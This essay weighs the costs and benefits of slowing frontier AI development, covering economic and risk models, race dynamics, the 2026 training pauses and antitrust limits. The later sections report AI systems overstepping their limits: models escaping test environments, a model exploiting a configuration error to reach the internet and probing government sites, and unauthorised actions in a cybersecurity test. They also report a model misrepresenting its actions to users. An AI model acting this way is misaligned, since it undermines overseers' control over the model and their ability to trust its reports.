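An example shows why reversibility matters. Suppose an AI tool causes a serious accident in one hospital out of 10,000 each month. If 1,000 hospitals use it, the first accident takes ten months on average to appear. If 10,000 use it, the first accident takes about one month. If hospitals can remove the tool immediately after the first accident, rapid adoption reveals the problem sooner without causing more accidents. But if removal takes three months, the cautious rollout causes another 0.3 accidents on average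 during that time, and the rapid one causes three.

Gans's argument is convincing for harms that are visible, limited and easy to stop, as the harms from most everyday uses of AI probably are. It is much weaker for the loss of control that Gan and Bostrom study, because people might not recover from the first accident. It also has little direct bearing on the pace of frontier development. A government could let hospitals and offices adopt today's models as fast as they like, learn from the results, and still slow the training of new ones. If people learn about harms through use, a pause in training gives them more time to learn from one generation of models before the next arrives.

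### Does faster progress shorten the danger?

Some economists argue that slowing down is a mistake even for someone who cares only about survival. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) starts with a world in which the annual risk of catastrophe depends only on the level of technology. If technology eventually makes that world safe, faster progress shortens the dangerous period before then. Suppose the period lasts a century at normal speed, with a 0.1% risk each year. The total chance of catastrophe is 9.5%. At twice the speed, the period lasts 50 years and the chance falls to 4.9%. If progress stopped partway through, the risk would continue indefinitely and catastrophe would eventually be certain.

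They also explain that the danger might decline because, as people become richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they willingly spend more on safety. Under good policy, risk first rises with technology and then falls, and faster growth makes the safer period arrive sooner.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument is strong against a permanent halt to all technology. It applies less easily to slowing AI, because it depends on all technologies speeding up or slowing down together. In one of their own examples, safety measures improve at a fixed pace while a dangerous technology accelerates, and the acceleration reduces a decent chance of survival to zero. Most people who want to slow AI are worried about this situation, and want to slow capabilities while safety research continues.

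The result also depends on state risk. If each new technology is like an experiment that might go wrong, running the experiments sooner leaves the total risk unchanged. But faster growth increases this kind of risk if the hazard rises more than in proportion to the rate of experimentation, according to a passage from the newer version of the paper, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026). Suppose that doubling the speed of development quadruples the step hazard per month. The company finishes in half the time, so its total step hazard doubles. There is then a finite ideal speed above zero. In that version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the speed with the least risk is typically above zero "and may easily be high".

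### The overhang objection

An overhang is a stock of unused chips or methods that builds up during a pause and allows a sudden jump when the pause ends. Critics argue that a pause would replace steady progress, which people can watch and adapt to, with a jump too sudden for them to do so. Bostrom lists this among the ways a pause could backfire. In his most extreme case, a pause lasts until ordinary consumer computers can run dangerous models and governments can no longer control them. The AI Futures Project has the same worry about its own proposals, and compares unused compute to "dry tinder" that could produce a very fast takeoff once an international agreement breaks down.

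Gan calculates that if a company pauses for 12 months at the start while its compute keeps doubling every six months, it resumes with four times as much compute and reaches the end only 5.2 months late. By Gan's formula, if compute doubled every 12 months, the pause would delay the end by about 7.6 months. If compute didn't grow at all, the delay would be the full 12 months.

A jump of roughly this kind happened in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network in the ImageNet contest, in which programs identify the objects in photographs. The network's error rate was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Its basic design dated from the 1980s, and most researchers had neglected it while chips got faster. Two graphics cards made for computer games were enough to train the network, though the compute used to train AI models has since doubled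 about every six months. But faster chips alone would not have produced the jump, because the network also needed a collection of more than a million labelled photographs that had not existed a few years earlier.

Whether chips would pile up during a deliberate pause depends on how long it lasts. Anthropic books most of its compute 12 to 18 months ahead, so a one-year pause would hardly affect deliveries, and Gan's assumption of steady growth seems about right for a pause that short. In a longer pause, companies without better models to sell would struggle to pay for more chips, and the growth of compute would probably slow. Progress in methods is harder to stop than growth in compute. The AI Futures Project expects that even under a complete ban on frontier training, researchers would keep finding more efficient ways to run existing models, and companies might prepare training data in advance.

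An early pause can reduce risk even if it leads to a sudden jump in capabilities afterwards. Gan considers the worst case for a pause, in which safety researchers learn nothing. A 12-month pause at the start then adds 0.028 of hazard while the company waits, but saves 0.201 because the company later moves through the higher levels faster and spends less time with dangerous models. The chance of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the risk instead, because the model the company keeps during the pause is too dangerous. The benefit of an early pause holds only if step hazard rises no more than in proportion to speed. If rushed steps are disproportionately dangerous, as people who fear an overhang usually assume, even an early pause could do harm.

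The best reply to the objection is to control what happens when the pause ends. Under learn-then-replay, the company has four times as much compute after a year but may use only an eighth of it for capabilities research, so it develops at its original pace. The compute overhang goes into safety research. A government that simply let a pause expire would lack this protection, as would the parties to an agreement that collapsed. The AI Futures Project considers the problem less pressing for one country acting alone, since such a slowdown can't last very long.

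### When an early delay is better

An early delay improves safety more than a late one if lessons from weaker models still apply to stronger ones and if powerful models are dangerous even before release. The company also has to spend the delay on safety and resume at a controlled speed. A late delay is better if researchers can learn far more from the final system, their earlier lessons are mostly out of date, and developers can contain that system while they study it.

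The evidence on whether lessons last is mixed. The 2016 description of reward hacking still fits today's agents, but monitoring models through their written reasoning is becoming less effective. Amodei is probably right that researchers learn much more from today's models than they did from those of 2023. So the last row of Gan's timing table, which assumes that productivity rises and knowledge fades, may be the most realistic. Even under those assumptions, a pause at the Automated Coder does almost as well as one at the ideal moment, and it avoids the risk of missing that moment.

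Pausing well before that point is harder to defend on these grounds. If a country can delay only about a year before a rival catches up, a year used in 2026 may not be available in 2028. Bostrom adds that people may decide an early pause was pointless and refuse a later one. The AI Futures Project instead expects early pacing to set a precedent and give officials practice. Both are guesses about politics, and a small early measure would test them while giving up less than a full pause would.

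The AI Futures Project recommends a trial in which companies devote at least 5% to 20% of their compute to published safety research. If companies took this compute from what they now use to serve customers, customers would get less compute, but frontier development would not slow, and the year of delay would still be available when stronger models arrived.

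## What would be lost by going slower?

In the same essay that called for a slower pace, Amodei wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If Amodei is right about the benefits, some people would die during a slowdown who would otherwise have lived.

The case against slowing AI development rests mostly on forecasts, because the benefits AI has already delivered are much smaller than the predicted ones and would remain after a slowdown.

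### Medicine so far

Some of the best evidence comes from breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of almost 106,000 Swedish women. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for the usual reading by two radiologists, with no more false alarms, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (HealthDay, 2026) reports that 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women surfaced between screenings with AI, compared with 1.76 without it, but that difference could be due to chance. These results concern detection, and it would take longer to find out whether fewer women die.

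New drugs are taking longer. The closest to American approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill. Its owner, Takeda, says about 70% of patients who took it in two large trials had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks. Takeda expects a decision from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in early 2027. BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* credits AI with the design, but the company that discovered the drug also relied on physics simulations. As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any AI-discovered drug, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*.

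China has conditionally approved a COVID-19 drug that scientists developed with help from AI. After another screening method reduced 49 billion compounds to just over 100, an AI model cut those to nine within days, according to Global Times' *China's first AI-assisted innovative drug approved for marketing*.

AI saves the most time before human trials begin. *AI in drug discovery* (Singh, 2026) describes a lung drug for which AI chose the biological target and designed the molecule. The drug was ready for preclinical testing in 18 months rather than the usual three or four years, and it did well in a trial with only 71 patients. But regulators approve only about 12% of drug candidates, a share that has hardly changed in decades, according to KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*. Companies built around AI get 45% of their drugs through the second phase of trials, compared with 29%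 across the industry, though PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* warns that the data are limited. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) adds that some prominent candidates have failed.

If slowing AI development delays a drug's discovery by a year, the drug reaches patients a year later, however long its trials take. Patients lose less if laboratories already have more good candidates than they can test, or if researchers can keep improving specialised drug-discovery models while frontier training stops.

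### Growth and science

In science, AI has achieved the most in mathematics, where results don't have to go through clinical trials. Its effect on the economy is harder to see. Furman (2026) estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that building data centres has raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the stock market boom that came with it. He calls the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large". Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also find small effects so far in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford is more optimistic and points to productivity growth of about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the previous decade. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* notes that spending on data centres could explain much of that growth.

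Forecasts of AI's effect on productivity differ widely. Furman expects annual productivity growth to rise from 1.5% to about 2.5%, not to the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for (冯, 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*). Acemoglu estimates that AI could add only about 0.07 percentage points a year (*AI's phony war?*).

If a slowdown postpones faster growth by a year, output will be lower in every later year than it would have been. For an American who consumes $40,000 a year, the annual loss is roughly:

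- $28 if AI adds 0.07 points to growth
- $400 if growth rises from 1.5% to 2.5%
- $3,100 if growth rises from 1.5% to 10%

A pause in training would probably postpone only part of AI's economic gains. Furman thinks businesses use a small fraction of what existing models can do, so productivity could keep rising even if the models never improved. The more immediate danger is to share prices. Furman estimates that if the data-centre boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, the economy would lose roughly the 0.6% of GDP they have added.

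### A year's delay, counted in lives

About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by a year would result in 6 million more deaths. The world has about 8.2 billion people, so the delay would still save lives on average if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.073 percentage points (6 million divided by 8.2 billion).

The threshold depends on the assumptions:

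| Assumption | Cut in extinction risk that makes up for a year's delay |
|---|---|
| AI prevents a tenth of deaths | 0.073 points |
| AI prevents half of deaths | 0.37 points |
| AI prevents 1% of deaths | 0.007 points |
| AI prevents a tenth, but slowing for a year postpones this by only three months | 0.018 points |
| AI prevents a tenth, and we count years of life instead of lives | 0.018 points |

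The last row assumes that each person AI saves gains 10 years, while extinction takes an average of 40 years from everyone. The gain is smaller because medicine postpones death, and many of the people it saves are old.

All these thresholds are low compared with the risks that worry supporters of a slowdown. Under the first row's assumptions, someone who puts the total chance of extinction from AI at only 1% would favour a year's delay if it removed about a fourteenth of that risk. But people disagree about how much a year's delay would reduce the risk.

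### Jones's model of growth and extinction

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for becoming richer. In the simpler of two models, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, assumes that each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by a rate g and brings a probability δ of human extinction. People should keep using AI until

v(c) = g/δ

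Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Americans act as though a year of life is worth about $250,000, and they consume about $40,000 a year, so v is now about 6. As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to lose by dying and less to gain from another purchase.

If g is 10% and δ is 1%, numbers that Jones chose for illustration, people should stop using AI when v reaches 10. How long that takes depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and people should use AI for 40 years, become 55 times as rich and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk. If δ is 2%, they should never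 start, because g/δ is only 5 and v starts at 6.

Jones's second model has a single risk of extinction at the moment people adopt AI. It also allows for longer lives, with life expectancy rising from 100 to 200 years. The highest risk worth taking is:

| Value of γ | Growth rises from 2% to 10% | The same, with lives twice as long | Unlimited consumption at once, no longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|
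| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

When γ is 2, even unlimited consumption makes a year of life only a sixth better than it is today, and ordinary growth would eventually provide much of that gain. Extra years of life don't lose their value in this way. A longer life and a lower risk of extinction both give people more years, so the prospect of curing diseases can justify accepting a risk of extinction that would be too high for greater wealth alone.

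These cut-offs apply to a choice between accepting the risk now and never using AI. They don't show that people should accept a 29% risk if waiting could reduce it, and Jones says it may be best to delay until the risk is lower. Houlden (2024) added the possibility of delay in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* and, after correcting an error in the code, found that a pause is sometimes the best choice.

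Jones (2025) later estimated what people should pay for safety in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* Americans' usual choices imply that each would pay about $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death. He finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI's existential risk is justified in most of the cases he considers, even if future generations count for nothing. The same $100,000 figure can be used to judge a slowdown. If Furman's growth forecast is right and a year's delay costs someone $400 a year for 40 years, that person loses $16,000 in total, which a cut of 0.16 percentage points in the risk of extinction would offset.

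### Bostrom on future people

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) argued that reducing the risk of extinction matters far more than avoiding delay. If humanity will one day settle other star systems, every second of delay does prevent more than ten trillion people from ever living, even by his most cautious estimate. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of the possible future, whereas extinction loses all of it. By his calculation, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

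That conclusion depends on counting the happiness people would have as a reason to bring them into existence. Bostrom also considered the view that only people who exist or will exist anyway matter. Someone who holds that view has to weigh the risk that living people die in a catastrophe against the risk that they die of old age while waiting.

Jones finds that concern for the future can also favour taking the risk. When he gives future people almost as much weight as present ones and assumes that AI doubles lifespans, the acceptable risk rises to about 91%, even with γ at 3. This is because his alternative is to do without AI's medical benefits forever, which leaves every later generation with shorter lives. Bostrom instead compares starting earlier with starting later, which is closer to the choice that most supporters of a slowdown have in mind.

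In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley object that Bostrom's 2003 argument would require the present generation to accept extreme sacrifices for small reductions in risk, and that a democratic government therefore cannot base its policy on it. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

### Bostrom on people alive today

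In his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal illness, because about 170,000 people now die every day. His analysis counts only people who are already alive.

His simplest calculation assumes that people have an average of 40 years left, and that superintelligence would give them the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for the rest of their lives, which implies about 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, building it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below 97%. If it gave people only 20 extra years, the same calculation would put the limit at 33%.

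Bostrom then considers how long to wait while safety improves. The best delay in years is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the risk of catastrophe today, r is the rate at which safety research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence. Bostrom sets m₀ at 1 in 40 and m₁ at 1 in 1,400. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months. If it halves every year, the best delay is 2.6 years. If it falls by only a hundredth each year, waiting isn't worthwhile, because people die faster than the danger declines.

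Bostrom's annual death rate of 1 in 40 makes delay look worse than it is. It implies about 205 million deaths next year, more than three times as many as his own figure of 170,000 a day. An average of 40 remaining years is reasonable, but Bostrom spreads the deaths evenly, and most of them come late in that period. With today's death rate, the best delay rises from eight months to roughly 11 years. That is too long, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, but the best delay is probably still well above eight months.

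The calculation also treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 97% of people, provided the survivors get 1,400 years each. Few people would accept the second option. Jones acknowledges a similar problem in his model, which treats the death of a tenth of the population like a one-in-ten chance of extinction, though many people think the risk of extinction is worse.

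In a discussion of the paper, Bostrom agreed that his calculation leaves out some of people's wishes, such as wanting the world not to end. He presents concern for people now alive as one part of a fuller ethical view that includes other important factors.

People alive today also have differing interests. Bostrom argues that people who are old, ill or poor should generally want superintelligence sooner, since they have less to lose and less time to wait. Giving extra weight to the worst-off would therefore shorten the best delay. But people of the same age can disagree because they expect different risks. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, worries that AI will kill him before he is 65, and finds the case for speed abhorrent in present circumstances (Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*).

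### Who would be allowed to continue

A slowdown could also do harm besides lost time. Lawmakers would have to decide whom it covers, and anyone they leave out could gain a lot of power. Bostrom warns that if they exempt national security, AI work may move from civilian companies to the military, with more emphasis on destructive uses and less public oversight. He thinks this would also make it easier to use AI in a coup. Licensing only two or three companies carries a similar danger, since they could use models internally that nobody outside can match. To enforce the rules, inspectors would need strong powers that a later government could abuse.

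Fast development can concentrate power too. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, the leading company may pull further ahead. A limit that binds government laboratories as well as companies could spread power more widely than unrestricted development would. Exempting the armed forces or a few favoured companies would probably concentrate it further. Bostrom sees fewer of these dangers in a voluntary slowdown by the leading developer, because it requires no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up, though the developer gives up its lead.

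Going slower would also weaken defences against people who misuse AI. During a pause, criminals could keep using models that are already published, while defenders couldn't get better ones. The loss is greatest where a stronger model would help defenders more than attackers. For example, software companies might use one to find and fix flaws before anyone exploits them. But attackers would eventually get stronger models too, and a fix helps only once people install it. Giving trusted defenders early access to new models would reduce the loss if a government slows the release of models, but not if it stops their development.

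A short pause might also become permanent. Bostrom points out that the people who lose most by waiting, the very old and the seriously ill, may never be the ones in charge, so each new group of officials may prefer to keep waiting. An expiry date on the pause would help, although a legislature can extend it.

### Time to adjust

A slower pace has benefits besides a lower risk of catastrophe. Amodei argues that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that more time for public debate is good. Workers might also benefit. If a working life lasts 40 years, about 2.5% of workers retire each year. Suppose AI eliminates a fifth of existing jobs. Over ten years, that is 2% a year, and employers could in principle manage it by not replacing people who retire. Over four years, it is 5% a year, and many workers would have to find other work. In practice, the jobs that disappear won't match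 the ones people retire from, so even the slower change would hurt some workers.

This benefit is also mostly a forecast. Carollo and colleagues find that AI's effects on the labour market so far are small and mixed. Brynjolfsson finds that new hires fell by about 16% across AI-related sectors, but technology companies had overhired in earlier years, which might explain the fall.

Predictions of fast growth and of great disruption tend to go together, because both depend on AI doing a large share of people's work. If Acemoglu is right, a delay costs the economy little, but workers also need little extra time to adjust. If growth is about to reach 10%, both the cost of delay and the value of that time are much higher. Someone who predicts enormous economic benefits and hardly any disruption needs to explain how AI will produce the benefits without the disruption.

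### Facts and values

Several of these disagreements are about facts. Research could show how many deaths AI is likely to prevent, and whether drug development depends on better frontier models or on faster trials. How much risk a year of safety work removes is also a factual question, though a much harder one. Whether a particular exemption would concentrate power is a factual question too.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. People differ on whether it matters that future generations come into existence, whether extinction is worse than the deaths it involves, and how to weigh a sick person's need for a cure against a child's interest in a safer world. How much extra consumption is worth is partly a factual question, because economists can study the risks people take for money, but those choices don't settle what risks a government may take on everyone's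 behalf.

How much we value future people matters most to the decision when a delay adds little safety. In Bostrom's 2026 model, which is unusually favourable to speed, waiting another year is worthwhile whenever it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than about 2.4 percentage points. Someone who also cares about future generations would normally agree. If a year lowered the risk by only a thousandth of a percentage point, the simple count of lives would favour going ahead, but Bostrom's 2003 argument would still favour waiting. People who expect a well-used year to remove several points of risk can therefore support a delay without agreeing on how much future people matter.

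## Would competing companies and countries slow down?

A company that slows down alone may lose its customers to a competitor, so its choice depends on what it expects the others to do. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their training for weeks at a time, but without an agreement to do so. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has committed to a slower pace.

### Why rivals race

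Suppose two developers must each decide whether to slow down or race, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers show how much one player values each result:

| | The other player slows | The other player races |
|---|---|---|
| This player slows | 3 | 0 |
| This player races | 4 | 1 |

Each player does better by racing whatever the other does, getting 4 instead of 3 if the other slows and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by slowing together. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to slow doesn't solve it, because each player gains by breaking the promise.

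Now suppose that rushing could cause an accident that would hurt the racer along with everyone else. If this danger cuts the lone racer's prize from 4 to 2, each player does best by matching what it expects the other to do. Mutual restraint is now stable, but so is mutual racing, and which one results depends on whether the players trust each other to slow. If p is the chance that the other player slows, slowing is worth 3p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so slowing is better when p is above one half.

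How much the players need to trust each other depends on the payoffs. An accident would also hurt the player who held back. If that lowers the 0 in the table to −1, each player has to be two-thirds sure that the other will hold back too. In Grace's game, which has a 50% chance of disaster, each has to be 80% sure.

Agreement about the danger matters as much as goodwill, because a single doubter can stop both players from slowing down. Suppose one player sees the danger but the other still values racing alone at 4. The doubter will race whatever the other player does, and the worried player, knowing this, will race too.

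Real companies also meet more than once, so they can punish cheating. With the original numbers, if both players race forever after one cheats, the cheat gains 1 in that round and loses 2 in every later round. If q is the chance of another round after each one, the expected loss is 2q/(1 − q), which is more than 1 when q is above one third. That condition is easy to meet for companies that release new models every few months. But the threat of punishment fails if a company thinks that recursive self-improvement will soon give somebody a permanent lead, because the company then expects no later round in which it could be punished. The threat also fails if nobody can detect the cheating.

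### Racing to the precipice

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled a more detailed race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each decides how much effort to put into safety. Effort on safety slows a team down. The first team to finish determines everyone's fate, and the probability that its AI is safe equals the team's safety effort.

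The teams also differ in how much they mind losing, which the paper calls enmity, e. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins as long as the AI is safe, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a catastrophe.

The result is easiest to follow in months. Suppose full safety takes 12 months, half the work gives half the chance of success, and the leader is L months ahead of a single follower. The follower can win only by spending at least L fewer months on safety than the leader does. That makes its own AI more dangerous, so it will sometimes prefer to lose. If both teams know where they stand, the leader can spend L/e months on safety, up to the full 12, before the follower is tempted to overtake it. The chance of catastrophe is then:

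| Leader's advantage | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 75% | 50% |
| 6 months | 50% | 0% |
| 12 months | 0% | 0% |

When enmity between rivals is at its highest, the leader can spend no more time on safety than the length of its lead. Halving the enmity has the same effect as doubling the lead, so better relations can help as much as months of extra research.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that adding more teams can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. Knowing how far along rivals are can increase it too. A team that knows it is one month behind can tell exactly how much safety work it would have to skip to win, whereas a team without that information may be skipping safety work for no reason.

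In this model, openness about progress could make a close race more dangerous. OpenAI now plans to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. But the teams in the model cannot make agreements. Once they can, each needs to know whether the others are keeping their word, and that information builds the trust that mutual restraint depends on. The model also leaves out any harm before the race ends, such as the Hugging Face incident, which happened during testing.

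### The pauses of summer 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic asked frontier developers to build a coordinated and verifiable way to slow down or pause if AI began improving itself faster than society could manage, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. In July the employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, similarly asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. It did not ask any company to slow down. Its signatories explained that companies and countries were under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao, a signatory who works at OpenAI, added that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

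That was slightly too pessimistic, because OpenAI had already begun to stop some of its work after the Hugging Face incident. It first prevented frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, and restarted each project only after checking it. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On 18 August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller runs continued so that researchers could study the models' behaviour. OpenAI also began monitoring its models much more closely, which uses about a fifth as much computing as the work being monitored and will continue to do so after the pause.

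The rest of the industry appeared to carry on. PYMNTS's headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasts OpenAI with Meta. Anthropic said in mid-August that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks, after two incidents that came to light in late July. In one, its Claude Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions during a British government cybersecurity test (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). The two companies' pauses probably overlapped, but for most of August the public knew only about OpenAI's, and a company can't respond to a rival's pause if it learns about it only afterwards.

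These pauses are weak evidence that companies will sacrifice their position for the common good, because each company had found that its models could escape its test environments, and fixing those environments was in its own interest. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who now works on safety standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

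### Nine hours in September

In September, the executives began to discuss slowing down together. Ghaffary and Metz report in *OpenAI open to slowing cutting-edge AI, CEO Sam Altman tells staff* that Altman told OpenAI's staff the company might slow down alongside several others, though some might refuse. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards.

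Amodei published his essay on the morning of 12 September. It set out a plan with three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the access of an employee.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step at once, whatever its rivals did. The other two depend on other people.

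Within an hour of the essay, Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, had posted "Dario is right". Altman agreed by lunchtime, and Hassabis said in the evening that the direction was correct but the details needed work. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, counts nine hours from the essay to Hassabis's reply. Support from three competitors was notable, but they endorsed a principle, which did not commit them to slowing down. David Sacks, the technology investor and former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that the whole thing was a bid for regulatory capture or an election-season trick.

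Sacks's challenge is a reasonable test of sincerity, but someone can honestly want everyone to slow down and still decline to go first. In both versions of the two-player game, slowing down alone is the worst choice when the other player races.

### Eleven days, then six weeks

OpenAI did stop again later that month, after one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. On 25 September it said it had paused training of its latest models, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites. It would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and it expected to pause again, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026).

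OpenAI's halt covered reinforcement learning and the internal use of its frontier models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that it lasted 11 days. During the halt, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their own test environments, and they found previously unknown flaws that engineers then fixed. OpenAI restarted training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

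OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model misrepresented its actions to users more often than earlier versions had, and acted without asking for permission. Anthropic launched Sonnet 5.5 on the same day, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. Anthropic had no obligation to hold back its model when a competitor's failed its tests, but this is what executives fear when they talk about slowing alone. OpenAI also diverted many of the engineers who run its products. Greg Brockman, its president, said it had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during the security work, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

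Anthropic followed on 30 November by postponing the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei said that no particular incident prompted the decision and that the delay would get longer if he wasn't satisfied with progress on safety by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period for new models, shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei suggested for the industry.

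This is better evidence than the summer pauses of a willingness to give up progress for safety, because Anthropic was not repairing a known breach. Dozens of engineers had already moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and related work, and more than 100 other employees were following. But the delay is only partial, because smaller research projects continue, and Amodei acknowledges that they will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

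OpenAI replied within hours but did not offer the same kind of delay. In a post called *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed evolving limits on how much more intelligent than people an AI may be. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each capability threshold. They wrote that the September halt had a "real competitive cost" and that OpenAI was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future, and that every frontier company should be willing to say the same.

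### Can restraint spread without an agreement?

Amodei thinks companies can be drawn into a "race to the top", in which one company shows that a responsible practice is possible and competitors copy it. Much of the pressure to copy comes from recruitment. When people join Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few such conversations.

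OpenAI's promise to admit outside evaluators, made within days of Anthropic's, fits this account. So do the two companies' overlapping training pauses, although incidents at both are a simpler explanation. The practices that have spread most easily let a company keep its place in the race. A long halt to training is different, because competitors can benefit from it without copying it. Amodei admits that his approach works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

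Investors have not yet discouraged companies from slowing down. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its delay, ABC News reports. Many things can move a share price in a day, and a delay of a few weeks may be too short to worry shareholders. But the rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that investors will punish any company that slows down at all.

### What antitrust law forbids

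Companies that don't trust each other to slow down could sign a contract not to train beyond a certain level for a year, but the contract could be illegal. American antitrust law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hard on competitors who agree to limit what they produce.

A good motive is a weak defence in an antitrust case. In the 1970s an American engineering society banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap work could endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument in 1978, because antitrust law doesn't let competitors decide for themselves that competition is harmful.

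Governments have also taken action against agreements that slow technology. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and they settled without admitting it. EU law explicitly covers agreements that limit "technical development", and in 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. An agreement between AI companies to slow down would differ in that it would delay a danger rather than a safeguard, but the companies would still have to persuade a court of that.

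Each company can legally slow down on its own, and companies can lobby together for a law that binds them all. They can usually write shared safety standards too, provided the benefits outweigh any harm to competition. Inviting a rival to slow down is legally riskier, even in public. In 2006 the US Federal Trade Commission charged Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, with using a call with investors to invite its only major rival to end a price war.

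Amodei concedes that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Altman says OpenAI doesn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Both are right, because a company needs no exemption to secure its own test environments or postpone its own model, but a binding agreement on how fast everyone may go is much riskier without one.

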